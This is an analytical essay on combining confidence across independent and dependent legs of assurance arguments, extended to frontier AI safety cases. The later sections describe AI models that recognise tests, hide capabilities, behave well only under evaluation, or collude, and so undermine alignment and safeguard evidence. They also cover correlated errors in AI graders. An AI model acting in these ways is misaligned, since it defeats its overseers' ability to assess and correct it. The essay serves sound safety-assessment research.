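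The reversal disappears, both here and in the milder example with 80% initial confidence, if a program is no more likely to pass against a wrong specification than against a right one. Programmers who work from a specification should be about as likely to match it whether it is right or wrong. The exception is a specification that is wrong because it leaves something out, which makes it easier to satisfy. For most projects, the bigger danger is probably that a second leg adds little confidence when people expect it to add a lot.

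### Where the comparison with duplicated systems breaks down

Two legs of a safety argument can give less confidence than one of them alone, because information from the second leg can cast doubt on something the first relies on. This differs from systems with two channels, the analogy Littlewood and Wright began with. If either channel can shut down a reactor, the pair is at least as reliable as the better channel, because the second channel does not stop the first from working.

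The order of the evidence doesn't change the final confidence, but the two legs affect it differently. Littlewood and Wright found no case in which adding clean tests to a successful proof lowered confidence, and they suspect it cannot happen in their model. The tests can still add very little. In one example, 19,921 clean tests alone raised confidence from 0.591 to 0.708, but after a successful proof they raised it only from 0.67018 to 0.67025.

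The analogy also fails when an assessor tries to build a two-legged model out of two one-legged models. Setting the number of tests to zero reduces Littlewood and Wright's two-legged model to a model of the proof alone. But a model of the proof alone has no oracle, so it cannot include the chance that the specification and the oracle are both wrong. The assessor has to add that chance, and it may matter more than anything in the separate models. Engineers can run a pair of channels on the same demands and count the joint failures, but they cannot do the same for the assumptions of one safety case, each of which is either true or false.

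In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) nevertheless calculate confidence piece by piece. They divide an assessor's opinion of each claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one, and use fixed rules to combine these opinions through the whole argument. For example, eight favourable results and no unfavourable ones give a belief of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2. If two legs relied on the same eight results and the assessor combined them as independent evidence, belief would rise to 0.89 and uncertainty would fall to 0.11, even though there was no new evidence. Herd and colleagues offer an averaging rule for dependent evidence. They acknowledge that real arguments often violate the independence their other rules require, for instance when several measurements use the same dataset,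 and they leave a systematic treatment to future work.

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) adapt Littlewood and Wright's network and recommend such networks for argument steps with complex dependencies. They say no automatic method can derive the network from the argument, because "it requires a creative act". Drawing the network can show an assessor where to look for more evidence. In their worked example, which uses invented probabilities, engineers first assess whether the specification is clear enough to test against. Requiring a good result from this assessment before testing begins roughly halves the chance that an incorrect system will pass.

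Someone must also supply the probabilities. Littlewood and Wright needed 12 numbers just for the case in which both legs succeed, even though they considered only two kinds of evidence and gave every variable except the pfd only two values. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto for the method that Bloomfield and Rushby use, calls it "seldom credible" that assessors could derive all the probabilities such a network needs.

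## Combining arguments whose dependence is unknown, with frontier AI as the test

Many assessors will not have a belief network they trust, but they still have to decide how much confidence two legs justify together. For most steps of an argument, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend simpler rules, which they published in December 2025 as part of the Assurance 2.0 method.

### Choosing a rule for each step

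An Assurance 2.0 argument is a tree. Evidence at the bottom supports small claims, which support larger ones, up to the claim that the system is safe. Reviewers first look for defeaters, meaning reasons why the argument might be wrong, and check that every step is logically sound. Only then do they estimate their confidence in the lowest claims and work upwards. The calculation at each step depends on how the supporting claims are related:

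| Relationship between two supporting claims | Calculation | Result for 95% and 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent legs | Multiply the doubts | 99.5% |
| Legs that overlap completely | Take the better leg | 95% |
| Claims about separate, equally important parts of the problem | Average the confidences | 92.5% |
| Steps that must all succeed | Multiply the confidences | 85.5% |

Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the first rule with the claim that a program contains no unreachable code, such as debugging routines that a fault might activate. Testing gives 95% confidence in the claim and static analysis gives 90%, leaving doubts of 5% and 10%. The product of these doubts is 0.5%.

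The rule treats each leg as removing a share of the assessor's concerns, and assumes that static analysis removes 90% of the concerns that remain after testing. It can also count the assessor's initial confidence twice, as multiplying the doubts did in Littlewood and Wright's example. For an assessor who starts 80% confident, applying the correction from that example gives a doubt of 2.3%, more than four times the rule's figure.

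### What a side claim should do

Bloomfield and Rushby require a side claim to justify treating the legs as independent, and they multiply the combined confidence by their confidence in that claim. If they are 90% confident that the legs are diverse and independent enough, the combined figure falls from 99.5% to 89.5%. They conclude that diversity adds little when the side claim is weak. But 89.5% is lower than the 95% from testing alone, so an engineer could raise the figure by removing the static analysis from the argument.

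This happens because the multiplication treats a failed side claim as the loss of all support. Some conditions do work that way. If both teams examined a different version of the program from the one in service, neither leg would be worth anything. Independence is different. If the legs turn out to overlap completely and the testing leg still stands, confidence should drop to 95%, not to zero. The law of total probability then gives

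0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95% = 99.05%.

Assessors should therefore multiply only by their confidence in conditions whose failure would invalidate the whole step, and handle independence separately, as in this calculation. Even the 99% may be too high, because the calculation keeps confidence in the testing leg the same after an overlap is discovered. That confidence would probably fall if the legs overlap because both rely on the same doubtful requirements document.

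An assessor who knows nothing about how the legs are related can claim only as much confidence as the stronger leg gives alone. Two legs that each give 49% confidence would together give 74% if they were independent. The true figure could be as low as 49%, if they remove exactly the same concerns, or as high as 98%, if they remove entirely different ones. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest trying several assumptions about dependence and investigating further if the result changes much.

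They also say that there is more room for error when confidence in each leg is low. That is true in percentage points, but the ratio of doubts matters more for safety, and it is larger when confidence is high. For two legs at 49% confidence, complete overlap roughly doubles the combined doubt, from 26% if the legs are independent to 51%. For legs at 95% and 90%, it raises the doubt tenfold, from 0.5% to 5%. Strong legs therefore need a better case for independence than weak ones.

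### Whether the numbers mean anything

Two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway, had already questioned this kind of calculation in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016). They examined 12 earlier techniques and found examples in which nine gave implausible results. Two of the other three had no worked example that they could reproduce.

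One of Graydon and Holloway's examples is an argument that engineers have dealt with 21 hazards. When the evidence about one hazard became strongly unfavourable, a technique by Ayoub and colleagues reduced the support for overall safety only from 0.80 to 0.77. Graydon and Holloway then relabelled 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what was known about it, and support fell to 0.08. In a technique by Zhao, Zhang, Lu and Zeng, cutting confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 85% to 0.1% reduced confidence in safety only from 89.5% to 86.4%.

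Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their reviewers would reject such arguments as unsound before calculating anything. Their method also multiplies by confidence in the hazard list, so 85% confidence in the list would give 76.5% confidence in safety, and 0.1% would give almost none. Multiplying makes sense here because an argument about the listed hazards provides no assurance against unlisted ones.

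That deals with the counterexamples, but Graydon and Holloway had a more basic objection. Nobody has trustworthy data on how strongly each kind of evidence supports each kind of claim, and people may trust a guess because it is written as an exact-looking figure. They think proponents must show that the techniques work, through controlled experiments or studies of past systems. The best evidence they found was an experiment with 31 master's students, but its designers had used the same data to calibrate and test the technique.

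Bloomfield and Rushby offer worked examples but no such test. They defend numbers as a supplement to logical review, useful for comparing arguments and deciding where more work is needed. They also point out that words can mislead, as when people interpreted "fair chance" differently before the Bay of Pigs invasion, which contributed to its failure. This is a good reason to use numbers to find the weak parts of an argument, but it does not mean a regulator should rely on the 99.5% figure.

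### Adding more weak legs

Assurance 2.0 requires reviewers to judge each leg sound before they count it. This limits how far people can make up for weak evidence by collecting a lot of it, which is tempting if the doubts about independent legs can be multiplied together. An invented example shows why the limit is sensible even for legs that pass.

Suppose that five legs support a claim and each leaves a doubt of 30%. If they are independent, the combined doubt is 0.3 to the fifth power, or 0.24%. Now suppose there is a 5% chance of a common cause that defeats all five. Each leg still has a total doubt of 30%, so its doubt when the common cause is absent must be about 26.3%. As before, take the worst case and count the claim as false if every leg fails. The combined doubt is then

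0.05 + 0.95 × 0.263^5 = about 5.1%.

| Number of legs | Doubt if independent | Doubt with a 5% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 11.6% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 6.7% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 5.0% |

The second and third legs are still valuable, but no number of legs can bring the doubt below 5%. Halving the chance of the common cause to 2.5% would bring it down to 4.7% with only three legs.

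The common cause would also be easy to overlook. In this example, the correlation between the failures of any two legs is only about 0.12, so assuming independence is not far wrong for a pair, but for five legs it understates the doubt by a factor of 21. An assessor should therefore look for assumptions that all the legs share, not just check the legs two at a time.

### How much confidence an AI safety case needs

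Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have also begun to write safety cases. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied Assurance 2.0 to an "inability" argument, which claims that a model is too limited to cause a certain harm. The harm was misuse of the model for cyberattacks. They found that 95% confidence in a seven-part fragment of the argument required 99.3% confidence in every part. They doubted that anyone could reach this level, especially for judgements about the future.

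All seven parts must hold, so they are not alternative legs, and each adds doubt. One step in the case is the claim that a dangerous AI function would be out of service within a week. This requires monitoring to detect a new kind of attack within a day, staff to update the safety case within five days, and the developer then to take the system offline within another day. The estimated confidence in these stages was 48%, 81% and 56%, which multiply to about 22%.

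Barrett and colleagues used the two calculations that Assurance 2.0 offered at the time, multiplying confidences and adding doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby have since stopped recommending these calculations for general use, because the results show very low confidence for any large argument, whatever its structure. They still consider multiplication exactly right for the three stages above, since each estimate assumes the earlier stages succeeded.

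Dependence has the opposite effect on parts that must all hold. If the same doubt affects all seven parts of the fragment, counting it seven times overstates it. With 99.3% confidence in each part, confidence in the whole fragment could therefore be anywhere from 95.1% to 99.3%.

Barrett and colleagues left open whether diverse arguments for a single claim would help. By the product rule, two independent legs, each with about 92% confidence, would give 99.3% confidence in one part of a safety case. But a common cause with a 1% chance of defeating both legs would by itself exceed the remaining 0.7% doubt. Whether diverse legs can give an AI safety case enough confidence therefore depends on what they have in common.

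### Assumptions that AI arguments share

A developer can argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability, that it has no intention of causing harm, or that safeguards would stop it. Much of the evidence for each of these seemingly different legs comes from tests, so all three rely on the assumption that tests reveal how the model will behave in use. A model that could recognise a test might hide an ability and also behave well, which would undermine the first two legs at once. If it also behaved differently when engineers tested its safeguards, it could undermine the third.

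Training methods can also share weaknesses. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended. They asked whether each technique could fail under each of seven conditions, such as a sudden jump in capability or a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. They start from a case similar to the example of weak legs, in which ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, and one in ten if they always fail together.

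Three of the techniques fit easily into current training: learning from human ratings, learning from another AI's ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. Dung and Mai judged that the last two were vulnerable to the same six of the seven conditions, and that learning from human ratings was vulnerable to five of those six. The sixth, collusion between AI systems, cannot corrupt ratings that come only from people. A developer who used all three techniques would have much less protection than their number suggests.

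Other combinations overlapped less. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai judged that only one of the seven conditions threatens both techniques, namely that good behaviour learned in training carries over to new situations in a dangerous way. That condition threatened six of the seven techniques, so it is the most obvious common cause to investigate.

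The two researchers call these judgements exploratory and give no probabilities for any of the conditions. Their text and summary table also disagree about iterated amplification, in which people break hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems. In the text they say that deception and collusion could defeat it, but in the table they mark it as safe from both. Still, a safety case that lists several training methods as separate legs needs this sort of comparison before anyone multiplies together the doubts about each method.

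### AI systems that check other AI systems

Using one model to check another may not provide an independent leg, because different models' errors can be correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. In one set of results, where 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

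Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a measure that adjusts for accuracy.

Neither result gives the probability that two models fail together. Kim and colleagues' main measure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it shows how often they gave the same wrong answer, not how often both were wrong. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, which would make even unrelated models agree. And if the official answer to a question is mistaken, the best models will tend to give the same correct answer and be marked wrong. The evidence from code is less consistent. In their 2026 comparison, Nogueira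 and colleagues found that failures were least correlated among stronger models.

Matching errors matter when one model grades another, because the grader will approve a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues found that model graders consistently overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, often most for models from the same company. They recommend checking each pair of grader and model against known correct answers. In safety work, the grader is part of the test oracle, the means of deciding whether an output is correct, so its errors cause the same problem as expected outputs taken from a faulty specification.

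The problem can also affect the confidence figures. Barrett and colleagues proposed using language models instead of a panel of experts to estimate the probabilities in a safety case. This would make the estimates easier to reproduce, but if the models share a blind spot, their agreement is weak evidence that the estimates are right.

### Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a real argument of this kind. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, claims that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely" in its models. A model is misaligned if it has aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic supports this conclusion with four weaker claims. It considers such misalignment "unlikely" given its experience with earlier models, "somewhat unlikely" given its experiments with training designed to be adversarial, "somewhat unlikely" to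 have been produced by the particular training behind these models, and "unlikely" given its assessment of their alignment.

The conclusion is stronger than any of the four claims supporting it, which is reasonable only if they do not all fail together. At least two share the weakness that misalignment might go undetected. Experience with earlier models is reassuring only if someone would have noticed their misalignment, and the alignment assessment is reassuring only if its tests would expose misalignment now. The limitations Anthropic lists include that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes and may have stronger hidden capabilities. Stronger hidden capabilities would also weaken the argument that the models are not capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

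The evaluation group METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low. But their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, not that the safeguards or the alignment training were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

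The reviewers' agreement adds less support than a separate leg would, because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and so were mostly judging the same evidence again. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The review does add the judgement that the argument, which appeared to have three legs (limited capability, alignment and safeguards), depended mainly on limited capability.

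That leg will not last if models keep improving. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined a different danger, with access to extensive non-public data, and also concluded that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. As capabilities grow, similar claims of low risk will have to rest more on alignment and safeguards, the two legs in which Jurkovic and colleagues had less confidence.
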